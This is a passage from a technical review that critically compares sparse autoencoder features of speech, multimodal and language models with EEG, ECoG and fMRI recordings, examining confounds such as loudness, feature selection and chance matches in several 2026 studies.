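where $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$th principal component. If a HuBERT layer's 768 outputs varied equally along 10 components and not at all along the rest, $d_{\text{eff}}$ would be 10. With 100 such components, it would be 100, and given enough data the layer would tend to predict more of almost any recording.

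In Shimizu and colleagues' study, larger speech networks explained more brain activity, as this account would predict, but larger networks also learn more about speech. Parra tested the effect of dimensionality by reducing the fMRI data to 50 components, and the main results held. However, the regression still had as many predictors as before, because Parra did not reduce the network activations. Jia's random numbers are a more direct control because they match the size of the activations, though they may not match how the variance is spread.

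Size can't be the whole explanation, because very small models sometimes do well. Feghhi and colleagues described each sentence's position and length with five numbers, and these reached about 65% of the average $R^2$ of GPT-2 XL, whose layers have 1,600 outputs. Shimizu and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 numbers to account for nearly everything that the earliest layers of the speech networks explained.

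Greater dimensionality should usually improve a layer's predictions in every region, which would leave $D$ unchanged. But it could affect the order of the layers if the regions differ in how noisy or complicated their responses are. With little data, a regression on a layer with few effective dimensions is less likely to fit noise, so that layer might predict a noisy region best, while a layer with more dimensions might predict a region with clearer signals best. Researchers could test for this by reducing every layer to the same number of components, with equal variance on each, before comparing them.

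### Which explanations affect the layer order

| Explanation | Overall score | Layer order |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Raises it even with random weights | Possibly, but the studies disagree |
| Longer time windows | Can raise it in regions with similar windows | Yes in Whisper, much less clearly in HuBERT |
| Simple properties of speech | Account for most of it | Describe the order and do not remove it |
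| Shuffled data | Raise it, especially in fMRI | Can reverse it |
| Position and word rate | Account for most of it in three text-model datasets | Not shown |
| Size of the activations | Can raise it | Only if regions differ in noise or complexity |

Time windows are the most serious rival explanation for the layer order, because they can produce a positive $D$ without any linguistic features, even when the recordings are properly divided. To measure their effect, researchers could replace the network's layers with spectrograms that cover progressively longer stretches of sound, then calculate $D$ for them. Only the amount by which the network's $D$ exceeds that value could count as evidence that its layers and the cortex share an order of features.

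## Sparse features of speech and audio networks compared with brain recordings

A shared layer order is weak evidence about which features the layers contain. Comparing the features with brain activity one at a time is more direct. Aparin and colleagues appear to be the only team to have done this for speech networks, and they used EEG. Another team compared sparse features with fMRI recordings, but in networks that process video, audio and text together.

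### The EEG test

Aparin and colleagues took their recordings and most of their method from a 2018 study by Broderick and colleagues, which looked for brain responses to word meaning. Broderick's team scored each word by how much its meaning differed from the words before it, then fitted a temporal response function (TRF) to see whether the EEG followed that score. Aparin and colleagues replaced the score with the strength of one SAE feature and assumed nothing about what the feature represented.

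1. Nineteen people listened to five three-minute audiobook excerpts, or 15 minutes each. The team analysed one electrode, Pz, on the midline towards the back of the head, because it was among the most informative in the 2018 study.
2. They computed SAE features for the same audio from the twelfth and last encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper. For each network, they picked 1,000 features at random from those that were active at least once a second on average.
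3. They filtered the EEG to keep frequencies between 1 and 8 cycles per second, and resampled the EEG and the features to 128 values a second.
4. Using six minutes of the recordings, they fitted a TRF for each feature and noted the lags at which its weight was highest and lowest.
5. Using the other nine minutes, they tested whether the weight was reliably positive at the first of these lags and reliably negative at the second.
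6. They applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are many tests.

About 1.5% of the HuBERT features (roughly 15) and 1% of the Whisper features (roughly 10) passed. Their responses were positive, negative or both, at lags between 0 and 500 milliseconds. Many were active mostly during particular vowels, such as "a", but not every time the vowel occurred. Aparin and colleagues conclude that at least some SAE features are well aligned with brain activity.

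Their appendix calls the second network Whisper-base, which has only six encoder layers, so they presumably mean Whisper-small, the version they used elsewhere. The percentages apply only to the more active features. With 50 of 6,144 features active in each frame and 50 frames a second, the average feature is active in about 0.4 frames a second, less than half the minimum for this test.

### Could the matches be chance?

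Two tests on each of 1,000 features make 2,000 tests per network. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 100 would pass by chance. With the correction, the smallest p-value has to be below

$$\frac{0.05}{2000} = 0.000025$$

and the threshold loosens only slightly for each one after that. This keeps the probability of even one false match in the set to 5% or less, so chance is a very unlikely source of 10 or 15. It also helps that the team chose the lags, from about 64 possible ones between 0 and 500 milliseconds, on separate data.

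All this assumes the t-tests were sound, but Aparin and colleagues don't say what they treated as independent observations. If these were the 19 listeners, the first feature to pass needed a t-value of about 5.3, which means an average weight about 1.2 times the standard deviation between listeners. Many features with real but weaker responses would fail, so the true share of features with some relationship to the EEG could be much higher than 1% or 1.5%.

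### Could the matches be loudness?

A relationship with the EEG need not mean that the brain represents the feature. Vowels are generally the loudest parts of speech, and EEG follows the sound envelope, the rise and fall of loudness over time. Suppose that the envelope $e(t)$ is the only thing the EEG responds to, with a TRF of $w_e(\tau)$. We can split the envelope into a part that follows the feature's strength $s(t)$ and a remainder $u(t)$ that is unrelated to the feature at any lag:

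$$e(t) = c\,s(t) + u(t)$$

The recorded response is then

$$r(t) = \sum_\tau w_e(\tau)\,e(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t) = \sum_\tau c\,w_e(\tau)\,s(t-\tau) + \Big[\sum_\tau w_e(\tau)\,u(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)\Big]$$

With enough data, a TRF fitted to the feature alone will have the weights $c\,w_e(\tau)$. This is a scaled copy of the response to loudness, although it will look like a response to an "a" feature.

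Luo and colleagues found that the loudness of speech produced a negative response about 100 milliseconds later and a positive one at about 200 milliseconds, while the loudness of background noise produced a negative response at about 400 milliseconds. Loudness can therefore account for both positive and negative responses, and for many of the lags that Aparin and colleagues found. But Luo and colleagues found these responses towards the front and centre of the head, so the effect of loudness may be weaker at Pz.

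Loudness might also explain why the vowel features skipped some vowels. A feature that responded mainly to stressed syllables, which tend to be louder, would also skip some vowels. Aparin and colleagues don't report whether the vowels that activated a feature were louder than the ones it missed.

Many features in a speech network must be related to loudness in some way, so if loudness were the whole explanation, we might expect more than 1% of them to pass. But the strict threshold could have excluded all but the features that followed loudness most closely. Fitting the envelope and the feature in one model would test this by showing whether the feature still improves predictions on new recordings.

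### Comparisons the EEG test lacks

In their other experiments, Aparin and colleagues compared the best features for recognising accents with randomly chosen ones, and SAE steering with steering along a direction calculated without an SAE. They report no such comparison for the EEG.

| Alternative predictor | What it would mean if it matched the EEG equally well |
|---|---|
| The sound envelope | The features may add nothing to loudness |
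| The 768 numbers in HuBERT's original activation | The SAE has not found better directions than the ones HuBERT already had |
| Features from a partly random SAE, like those Korznikov and colleagues trained | The match does not depend on fully learning the dictionary |
| SAE features from a copy of HuBERT with random weights | The match does not depend on anything HuBERT learned |

These comparisons would be especially useful here because the test examines features individually. A single feature's TRF depends on its direction, unlike ridge and RSA scores, so the method could favour one set of directions over another if researchers applied it to both. Training a second SAE with a different random seed would also help. If the 15 HuBERT features that passed are typical of layer 12, seven or eight of them would have no close counterpart in the second SAE.

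### Lags near zero

Some features matched the EEG at almost zero lag, even though the brain needs time to process a sound. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the networks' access to later audio, which allows a feature to mark the end of a vowel. Suppose "ay" lasts 150 milliseconds and the brain's response peaks 150 milliseconds after the vowel begins. A feature that activates at the end of the vowel will coincide with that peak, so the measured lag will be zero.

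Access to later audio can also make the lag longer than the brain's actual delay, which happens when a feature activates before the sound it depends on. We therefore can't use the lags to determine how long the brain took to process anything.

This makes it harder to test a hierarchy with EEG. With a single electrode, the test would have to rely on timing instead of location. Aparin and colleagues also used only layer 12, so they could not compare timing across layers. Even with more layers, a difference in lag could reflect when the features activate within a sound instead of when the brain processes it.

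### Speech networks and more precise recordings

ECoG and fMRI could at least separate the regions, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to compare either with SAE features from a network trained on speech. *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026) cites work that applied SAEs to networks trained on EEG, but those networks model the brain signal, not speech. Other studies have compared SAE features with fMRI, including *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) and *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), but the features came from text models.

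A study of this kind would need a good acoustic baseline. The six sets of simple features that Shimizu and colleagues used with the Podcast recordings would be a good start, because each set explained some activity that the others did not. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) provides another possible baseline. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly edited a program that calculated features directly from the waveform. These features predicted ECoG about as well as Whisper did and explained some activity that Whisper missed.

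The two most useful groups of features in that program were a cochleagram, which resembles a spectrogram but imitates the filtering of the inner ear, and filters that respond to how quickly the sound changes. Spectral flatness, which measures how noise-like a sound is, reached 29% of the full model's performance on its own. Vowels have lower spectral flatness than sounds such as "s", so a vowel feature could match an electrode that responds only to flatness, even after controlling for loudness.

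### Brain-Scope

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, trained SAEs on three "omni" models, which process video, audio and text together. They used ridge regression to predict the responses of 1,000 small areas of cortex, or parcels, from the SAE features, and they call the SAEs and the regression together Brain-Scope. They mainly aimed to improve the models by organising parts of them like the brain, but they also tested whether the features that match the brain recur in different models.

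The fMRI recordings came from four people who watched six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, with one scan every 1.49 seconds. Zhang and colleagues averaged the four people's responses and used a standard atlas to group the parcels into seven large networks, such as the visual network.

1. They trained one SAE on a layer halfway through each model, using video, audio and subtitles as input. Each dictionary has 8,192 or 16,384 features.
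2. They correlated each feature's activity over time with the average response of each of the seven brain networks.
3. For each brain network, they kept the 50 entries that matched it most selectively. After they removed duplicates, 185 features remained for Qwen3-Omni, 184 for Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and 190 for MiniCPM-o 4.5.
4. For each pair of models, they matched these features one to one so that the average correlation between partners was as high as possible. This used 13,383 time points from *Friends*.

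They repeated the matching with 30 random sets of the same size, taken from the remaining features. They also tried more than 12,000 time shifts of one model's activity relative to the other's.

| Pair of models | Brain-aligned features | Random features, average | Shifted in time, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni and Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 0.526 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.042 | 0.039 |
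| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.507 | 0.037 | 0.038 |

The brain-aligned features matched about 13 times as well as the random ones. The low scores after shifting show that the match depends on both models receiving the same scene at the same time.

However, the random sets would have scored badly even if every feature recurred. Suppose each of the 16,384 features in Ming-flash-omni-2.0 had an exact twin in MiniCPM-o 4.5. Random sets of 184 and 190 features would contain only about

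$$\frac{184 \times 190}{16{,}384} \approx 2$$

pairs of twins, and the average correlation would stay close to zero. The brain-aligned sets had a large advantage because Zhang and colleagues used the same brain responses to choose both. Their result shows that this way of choosing picks out similar features in different models. It does not show that brain-aligned features recur more often than other features do. A fairer test would look for each feature's best partner in the whole of the other dictionary, and compare the results for brain-aligned features and equally active features of other kinds.

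Selecting features with the same brain responses probably can't explain the whole match. If two features each had a correlation of $\rho$ with the same brain response and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.53 would require $\rho$ to be about 0.73, but even regressions on four whole layers of these models reached average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.38 across the parcels. The matched features therefore probably respond to the same things in the programme, which could be speech but could also be faces, music or the audience's laughter.

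For the same reason, the study provides little evidence about features for sound. The three models predicted brain activity nearly as well from audio alone (0.33 to 0.34) as from all the inputs together (0.36 to 0.38), but that comparison used whole activations, not SAE features. The seven-network atlas also has no separate auditory network and places most of the auditory cortex in the somatomotor network. The study used one layer per model and didn't subdivide the auditory cortex, so it has no layer order or cortical hierarchy to compare.

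### Removing the brain-aligned features

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models use the features, which the EEG test did not do. They set about 100 brain-aligned features in each model to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of other features. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on OmniBench, a test with questions about images and sound, fell from 61.3% to 51.7% without the brain-aligned features and to 60.8% without the other features.

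The OmniBench result is evidence that some brain-aligned features matter to Qwen3-Omni's answers. Across all five tests, however, removing the brain-aligned features lowered Qwen3-Omni's score by only 1.7 percentage points more than removing the comparison features did, and there was almost no difference in the other two models. The team tried to choose comparison features that were equally active, but the ones they chose were less active on individual tokens. Removing them therefore disturbed the model less, which could account for some of the difference on OmniBench.

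### Four viewers

Four participants are enough for some of these conclusions. After choosing the features, Zhang and colleagues compared one model with another, so the matching involved no brain data. The large amount of recording per person also makes it easier to detect a weak relationship between a feature and the average response. But more scans of the same four people can't show whether brain data from other people would lead to the same choice of features.

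The four participants did not agree closely. For each of 2,362 eight-second windows, the team identified the brain network that was most active relative to its usual level. When they did this separately for two pairs of participants, the pairs agreed on 35% of windows, compared with 14% expected by chance. All four participants agreed on only 6%. The team also ranked seven models by how well they predicted brain activity, and the order was nearly the same for every participant, but that result doesn't show whether individual features are consistent. To test that, the team could repeat the feature selection separately for each pair and count how many of the roughly 185 features both pairs share.

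## Sparse features of language models compared with brain recordings

The most developed comparisons between dictionary features and the brain use language models, which take in text instead of sound. These studies therefore can't test the part of the hierarchy that runs from sound to word, although the features can still correlate with the acoustic properties of particular words. The studies are relevant to speech networks because most of the participants listened to speech, and because they include comparisons that the EEG test lacked, such as random sets of features and a Matryoshka dictionary.

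### Predicting a voxel from a few features

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used recordings of eight English speakers who heard 200 sentences, three times each, in an unusually strong 7-tesla fMRI scanner. The features came from two published dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: an ordinary SAE with about 16,400 features and a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768.

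1. They averaged each feature's strength over all the tokens in a sentence. They also calculated the sentence's average surprisal, which is high when Gemma gives its words a low probability.
2. For each voxel, they kept the 8,000 features most closely related to its responses to the training sentences.
3. Lasso regression selected a small number of these features.
4. They fitted a ridge regression to the selected features and surprisal, then tested it on the fifth of the sentences they had held out. They repeated this until they had tested every sentence.

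Lasso selected 18 Matryoshka features per voxel on average, and they predicted the voxels about as well as all 2,304 coordinates of Gemma's original activation. The ordinary dictionary did somewhat worse. When Lepori and colleagues applied Lasso to the original activation, it also selected a similarly small number of coordinates, so needing few predictors is not special to the dictionary.

Unlike a ridge score, a Lasso score depends on the choice of axes, so this comparison could have favoured the Matryoshka features over Gemma's own coordinates, but the two performed equally well. The result shows that layer 12 contains information about what the voxels respond to, but it gives no reason to prefer the dictionary. In vision, however, Longon and colleagues found that SAE features predicted brain responses better than the original activations did.

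Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, also matched the score of a dense model, using fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. Their dictionary has 1,000 "concept atoms" and comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent individual words. They argue that a regression on dense embeddings cannot reveal which concepts a voxel prefers. Suppose an embedding of only two numbers represents time, space and number by three directions, $\mathbf{f}_1$, $\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_3$, at 120 degrees to one another. The three directions add up to zero, so

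$$1\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0\,\mathbf{f}_2 + 0\,\mathbf{f}_3 \;=\; 2\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 1\,\mathbf{f}_2 + 1\,\mathbf{f}_3$$

The left side describes a voxel that responds only to time, and the right side describes one that responds to all three concepts. The regression has the same weights in both cases, so the weights cannot distinguish the two voxels. A sparse code avoids this problem by giving each concept its own column, which lets the regression separate the concepts as long as they do not always occur together.

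This is a good reason to use a sparse code when mapping the brain, and Zeng and Gallant used their sparse code to separate overlapping maps of time, space and number. But it doesn't show that the brain favours those particular atoms, because the dense embeddings predicted the recordings equally well. The study also used representations of single words, so it provides no evidence about the features a network computes from context.

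### What the selected features respond to

Earlier work on the 200-sentence recordings found two main patterns in how voxels respond. One follows how difficult a sentence is to process, and the other follows how abstract or concrete its meaning is. Lepori and colleagues took 20 voxels per participant from each end of each pattern and looked at which Matryoshka features Lasso selected for them.

The features matched the earlier descriptions. In 156 of the 160 voxels that responded more strongly to abstract sentences, Lasso gave a negative weight to a feature for places and scenes. In 144, it gave a positive weight to a feature for informal talk about emotions and relationships. A third feature, for people involved in events, lowered the predicted response of the "abstract" voxels but did not reliably predict the response of the "concrete" ones. A single scale from abstract to concrete would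 not have revealed this difference.

The 156 selections are closer to a single finding than to a discovery repeated across eight brains, because the team had chosen the voxels for following the same pattern over the same 200 sentences. Any feature that tracked this pattern well would tend to appear in nearly all the voxels. The finding is that the scenery feature tracks the difference between abstract and concrete sentences, which is still useful to know because nobody trained the dictionary to make this distinction.

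The lists of features selected for individual voxels are much less stable than the list of features most popular across voxels. When the team split the sentences into two halves and ran the selection on each, the two lists of the 15 most popular features shared 11. For a single voxel, the average overlap (features on both lists divided by features on either) was only 0.24 for the "abstract" group and 0.19 for the "concrete" group. If each half had selected 18 features, the two lists would share about seven in the first group and six in the second. We can reasonably interpret the features that recur across many voxels, but we should not treat one voxel's list as a description of what that voxel represents.

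Feature 44, one of the two features selected most often in the language regions, probably matched the brain because the voxels responded to rare words, which have little to do with the feature's role in Gemma. The feature activates on the first token of a sentence, and averaging over the sentence turns this into a measure of length. For example, a strength of 1 becomes 1/8 in a sentence of 8 tokens and 1/12 in a sentence of 12. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a sentence with more tokens contained more rare words that Gemma splits into pieces.

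Lepori and colleagues identified this, and it does not undermine their purpose, which is to interpret the brain. They argue that doubts about whether SAE features affect a model's behaviour do not apply to their method, because they need only a readable set of predictors. But the argument from alignment to validation depends on its fifth premise, that a match with the brain is evidence about what the network computes. Feature 44 is a clear counterexample, because its reliable match provides no such evidence.

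### General features and specific ones

The study is also the only comparison with language models that directly tests dictionary nesting. Its Matryoshka dictionary has five nested sizes, which divide the features into five blocks, from most general to most specific.

| Block | Features | Active in at least 1 of the 200 sentences | Active in at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, most general | 128 | 122 | 45 |
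| 2 | 384 | 342 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,536 | 1,186 | 41 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 3,397 | 51 |
| 5, most specific | 24,576 | 5,921 | 37 |

The first block makes up 0.4% of the dictionary, but Lasso used it far more than the others. A regression limited to these 128 features predicted the language regions better than one given all the remaining features. The preference for early blocks also appeared in recordings of people listening to nine stories. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the brain and the model share the features that carry the most general information, and they call this correspondence nontrivial.

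They also point out that a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If some of those neurons respond to dogs, others to horses and others to cows, the voxel will appear to respond to animals in general. The language regions could therefore contain features as specific as any in Gemma without fMRI detecting them. The team replies that a set of general features could also have failed to predict the voxels. That is true, and it makes the success of the first block informative. But the claim that the brain prefers general features also requires the failure of the later blocks to be informative, which the reply doesn't show.

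Rarity is another possible explanation, since a feature active in two sentences can't help much to predict responses to 200. But it can't be the whole explanation, because each block has a similar number of features active in at least 50 sentences (last column of the table).

The number of candidate features is harder to dismiss. Even if no feature were truly related to a voxel, the best of 128 independent features would have a correlation of about 0.22 with it by chance over 160 training sentences. For the best of 10,846 features, the number outside the first block that were active at least once, the correlation would be about 0.32. The larger set therefore contains many more misleading features that Lasso could select, which would lower its score on new sentences. Drawing the same number of active features from every block would make the comparison fairer.

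Even a fair comparison might provide little evidence about nesting. Matryoshka training makes the first block capture the directions in which Gemma's activations vary most. Principal component analysis also finds these directions, without any features or hierarchy. If the first 128 principal components predicted the voxels equally well, that would show that fMRI responses follow the largest variations in Gemma's activations. The team notes that earlier work found something similar for the low-dimensional structure of language representations.

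The evidence supports a weak claim about nesting, that the dictionary's more general features capture most of what fMRI can detect. It doesn't test whether a general feature is the parent of a specific one.

### Do language regions differ in their features?

If features formed a hierarchy across the cortex, predicting different regions should require different features. Lepori and colleagues compared three frontal and two temporal regions of the language network. Surprisal alone predicted the frontal regions relatively well, and in the middle frontal gyrus neither dictionary features nor the original activation significantly improved on it. Both clearly improved predictions in the temporal regions. The improvement was also smallest in the middle frontal gyrus, and was largest in the anterior temporal region, in the stories and in a third dataset in which five people read 1,000 sentences.

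Surprisal is a single number calculated from Gemma's output, so the frontal result is evidence that the model's next-word predictions are relevant to the brain, but not that any of its internal features are.

The team then tested whether the features selected for one voxel could also predict another. They kept the sign of each weight and refitted only its size. The average score, as a share of the noise ceiling, was 0.51 when the two voxels were in the same region and 0.50 when they were in different regions. Lasso selected 828 features at least once across the whole network, but a small group of them was selected for many voxels and in all eight participants. This suggests that the regions share a set of features, rather than forming a sequence with different features in each.

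The scores depended more on the participant than on the brain region. They averaged 0.61 between voxels in the same person and 0.49 between voxels in different people. Noise may explain some of this gap, because voxels in the same scan share some of their noise and the team used every sentence to select the features.

Kleinman and Goldstein (2026), in *Back to the Feature*, reached a different conclusion with ECoG recordings of people listening to a spoken story. The language model's original dimensions that contributed to the match with the recordings looked similar across cortical regions, and before and after the start of a word. When they instead used Lasso to select SAE features, they found distinct sets for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and for the two periods. They attribute the similarity seen with the original dimensions to each dimension mixing several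 meanings.

This result is potentially the most favourable of these to a dictionary, because the features show a difference between the regions that the original axes do not. But the two lists could differ even if the regions respond in the same way, because a large dictionary contains many similar features, and Lasso may keep one for the first region and its near-duplicate for the second. In the 200-sentence study, two sets of sentences produced largely different lists even for the same voxel.

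The difference between the two gyri's feature lists is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the difference between two lists from the same gyrus. Predicting one gyrus from the features selected for the other would be a more direct test. If the superior temporal features predicted the inferior frontal gyrus poorly, near-duplicate features could not explain the difference.

The two studies may be compatible. ECoG can separate responses a fraction of a second apart, while the fMRI study reduced each sentence to one response per voxel. The superior temporal gyrus also includes areas that process speech sounds, whereas the fMRI study included only regions that responded more to sentences than to nonwords.

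### A group of voxels that responds to people

Some voxels responded consistently to the 200 sentences but followed neither of the two main patterns. Lepori and colleagues call these voxels ghost voxels and used dictionary features to find out what they respond to. They began with 20 per participant, 160 in total. The features predicted most of them poorly, but 32 formed a cluster that the same features predicted well. Ten features characterised the cluster, including ones for relationships and emotions, people taking part in events, and possessive pronouns.

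The team then applied these ten features to another 1,490 ghost voxels in the left hemisphere, without using their location, and predicted 275 of them well. They counted a voxel as aligned if at least seven of its ten weights had the same sign as in the original cluster.

| Well-predicted voxels in five participants | Total | In the left temporoparietal parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 178 | 143 (80.3%) |
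| Not aligned | 86 | 20 (23.3%) |

The parcel marks an area that earlier studies linked to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. The location of the aligned voxels is better evidence than a prediction score, because nothing in the method pushed them towards one part of the brain. If the people-related labels had been meaningless, the voxels would probably have been more scattered, or clustered somewhere with no known connection to people.

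The evidence is weaker than the count of 143 voxels suggests, though, because neighbouring voxels tend to respond alike. The voxels are closer to five independent observations, one for each participant who showed the pattern. The other three participants had at most three aligned voxels each. The team did not test theory of mind in any of the eight participants and does not claim that these voxels perform it.

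The finding supports the interpretation of a group of features more than it supports the dictionary. The study does not compare the ten features with a simple count of names and pronouns or with another set of directions in Gemma's activations, either of which might have picked out the same voxels.

### Semantic features and the middle layers

The middle layers of language models usually predict the brain better than the early or late ones. Guo and colleagues tried to explain this by sorting features according to what they represent. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, and used fMRI recordings of eight people who each heard about six hours of stories. GPT-4 classified each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical (related to the form of a word), predictive or other, based on the 20 tokens that most activated it.

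They then predicted the recordings with ridge regression, using all the features in a layer, only the semantic ones, or a random set of the same size. The table gives the average correlations for GPT-2 XL, with the difference between the semantic and random sets in the last column.

| Layer | Share of features that are semantic | All features | Semantic | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
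| 4 | 12% | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 27% | 0.258 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 39% | 0.297 | 0.271 | 0.187 | 0.084 |
| 24 | 41% | 0.304 | 0.285 | 0.198 | 0.087 |
| 36 | 27% | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.154 | 0.044 |
| 44 | 22% | 0.198 | 0.132 | 0.107 | 0.025 |

At layer 24, the semantic features scored nearly as high as the whole dictionary. A second random set, matched as closely as possible on total variance instead of number of features, reached 0.213. The features labeled semantic therefore predict the brain recordings better than randomly chosen features do.

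But the random sets' predictive performance also rises and falls across the layers, and peaks at the same layer. This is partly because the sets change size. The semantic set grows from about 2,000 features at layer 4 to 6,700 at layer 24, then shrinks to 3,600 at layer 44, and the random set changes with it. The column for all features has the same peak, even though it uses 16,384 features at every layer. Middle layers therefore predict the recordings better whether or not we single out the semantic features.

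The last column is better evidence for the explanation Guo and colleagues propose. Semantic features were hardly better than random ones at layer 4 but much better at layer 24. Elsewhere, the paper gives the random score at layer 24 as 0.161 instead of 0.198, but the lower number would only widen the gap.

The feature labels suggest that the layers of GPT-2 XL progress from word form to meaning to prediction, a claim that doesn't depend on the brain recordings. Lexical features made up 55% of the first dictionary and 5% of the last. Semantic features were most common at layer 24, and predictive features at layer 44, where they made up 37%.

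The team repeated the SAE training with three random seeds, and the results hardly changed. The scores therefore do not depend on one particular dictionary, but we also can't use them to determine which dictionary is right.

They also replaced the semantic features with their average values and measured how much worse the brain predictions became. They describe the result as consistent with a causal role for these features. But they measured the effect on predictions of brain activity, not on GPT-2 XL's output, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the features. The reported drop of 0.14 in squared correlation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's figure of 0.092 for the variance explained by the full dictionary.

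### Testing a map of meaning

Guo and colleagues also tested where different kinds of meaning appear in the cortex. They used three earlier neuroscience research programmes to predict which of five regions should respond most to each of five kinds of semantic content: concrete things, events, emotions, social or mental life, and space. They marked ten of the 25 combinations as predicted. For example, they expected emotional content to matter most in the anterior temporal lobe and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. They then measured how well each kind of feature predicted each region's responses.

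Seven combinations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and six of these were among the ten predicted. If every combination had been equally likely to be significant, the probability of at least six would be

$$p = \frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{10}{7}\binom{15}{0}}{\binom{25}{7}} = \frac{3{,}270}{480{,}700} \approx 0.007$$

The paper is inconsistent about its result. The text lists eight significant combinations instead of seven, all of them predicted, which would make the probability far smaller. One of the ten predictions also rests on a single research programme, although the stated rule required two. Neither discrepancy weakens the conclusion, but it is unclear which version of the result is correct.

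The calculation also assumes that the regions were equally easy to predict, but they weren't. Semantic features predicted the posterior temporal region best, which also had the most predicted combinations (three). The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex had the lowest score and only one predicted combination. Some overlap would therefore appear even if every kind of feature behaved alike. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole result. If significant combinations had filled the best-predicted regions first, about four of the seven would have been among the predictions.

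The team repeated the test with other descriptions of the stories. The last column shows the rank correlation between the observed and predicted maps.

| Description | Overall score | Significant combinations | Agreement with the predicted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic SAE features | 0.285 | 7 | 0.72 |
| Principal components | 0.251 | 3 | 0.38 |
| Ratings of individual words | 0.194 | 2 | 0.31 |
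| Random features | 0.198 | 0 | 0.04 |

The word ratings were at a disadvantage because they covered concreteness, pleasantness, emotional intensity and social content but not space or events, which account for four of the ten predictions. They also gave each word the same value in every context. A stronger alternative uses a language model to answer about 100 yes-or-no questions about the text. Its overall score of 0.278 did not differ significantly from that of the thousands of semantic features, but Guo and colleagues do not report how well the question-based method reproduced the map.

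The principal components are the most relevant comparison for a dictionary of SAE features because they describe the same activations with different axes. The SAE features reproduced the map much better, which is evidence in their favour, but mainly evidence that they are easier to interpret. To map emotional content, a researcher first has to find the directions that represent emotion, and this is easier with sparse features than with components that each respond to many unrelated words.

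### How much depends on the labels

All of these results depend on GPT-4's labels, so Guo and colleagues checked the labels. Two graduate students relabelled 500 features. The paper reports that they changed 11% of the semantic labels, though its detailed results imply 18%. Another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, agreed closely with GPT-4 about which features were semantic. Changing 20% of the labels at random reduced the agreement with the predicted map only from 0.72 to 0.58. Ordinary labelling mistakes are therefore unlikely to have produced the map.

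Heap and colleagues showed with random networks that a feature can have a correct label even if the network never learned it. GPT-4 would presumably classify a feature for "terrified" as emotional whether or not the model had learned anything. An unlearned feature like this would also be active at the emotional moments of a story, and might predict activity in the same brain regions as a learned one.

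Running the test on a copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights would show how much of the map depends on learning. The poor result for word ratings suggests that context matters and that a random network would do worse, but the ratings are too limited to show this conclusively. Until someone makes this comparison, the map supports the grouping of features by subject but not the individual features. The map is also not evidence that features are nested, because the team trained ordinary SAEs.

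The study's evidence from reading times is weaker than it appears. The team compressed the semantic features to 50 principal components and added them to a model that predicts how long people take to read each word. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, rose by 38.4 for one collection of texts and by 24.7 for gaze duration in another. Fifty predictors unrelated to reading times would raise it by about 25 on average. If all 50 components entered the model separately, as the paper describes, the gain for gaze duration is no better than chance, even though the reported p-value is below 0.001. The compression also mixes the features, so even a large gain would not be evidence for one dictionary over another.

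### Features that the brain and the model do not share

Researchers who take features from a model and then look for them in the brain can't discover what the brain represents and the dictionary lacks. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses this by learning features from both systems together. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that reconstructs two sets of activity from one list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$. In simplified form,

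$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{model}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{model}}\,\mathbf{z}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{brain}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{brain}}\,\mathbf{z}$$

The method labels a feature as shared if it helps to predict both the model's activations and the brain responses, and as specific to the model or the brain if it helps to predict only one of them. In fMRI recordings of people listening to natural speech, features for language about the body, family and action tended to be specific to the brain, while features for colloquial expressions tended to be specific to the model.

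Unlike scoring a whole layer, this method can show that an individual feature doesn't match the brain. However, the crosscoder is trained partly on brain recordings, so those recordings can't independently confirm the features it labels as shared. The labels also aren't direct evidence about a dictionary trained on the model alone, or about whether features are nested.

The "brain-specific" label on families and relationships may mean that listeners respond to these subjects more strongly than their share of a model's activations would suggest. It can hardly mean that language models lack the concept, since Gemma has a feature for it. Colloquial expressions could appear specific to the model because each one is too brief or too rare in the recordings for fMRI to detect a response. Training the crosscoder on half of the listeners and checking the labels on the other half would show which differences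 are consistent, and repeating the check with ECoG would show which ones depend on the slow fMRI signal.

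## When agreement with the brain counts as validation

A feature can match the brain for reasons that have little to do with its role in the network, as Gemma's feature 44 did by tracking rare words. The fifth premise of the argument from alignment to validation is that agreement with a brain is evidence about what the network computes. Anyone who relies on this premise needs a way to tell informative matches from matches like feature 44's.

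### Convergent and discriminant validity

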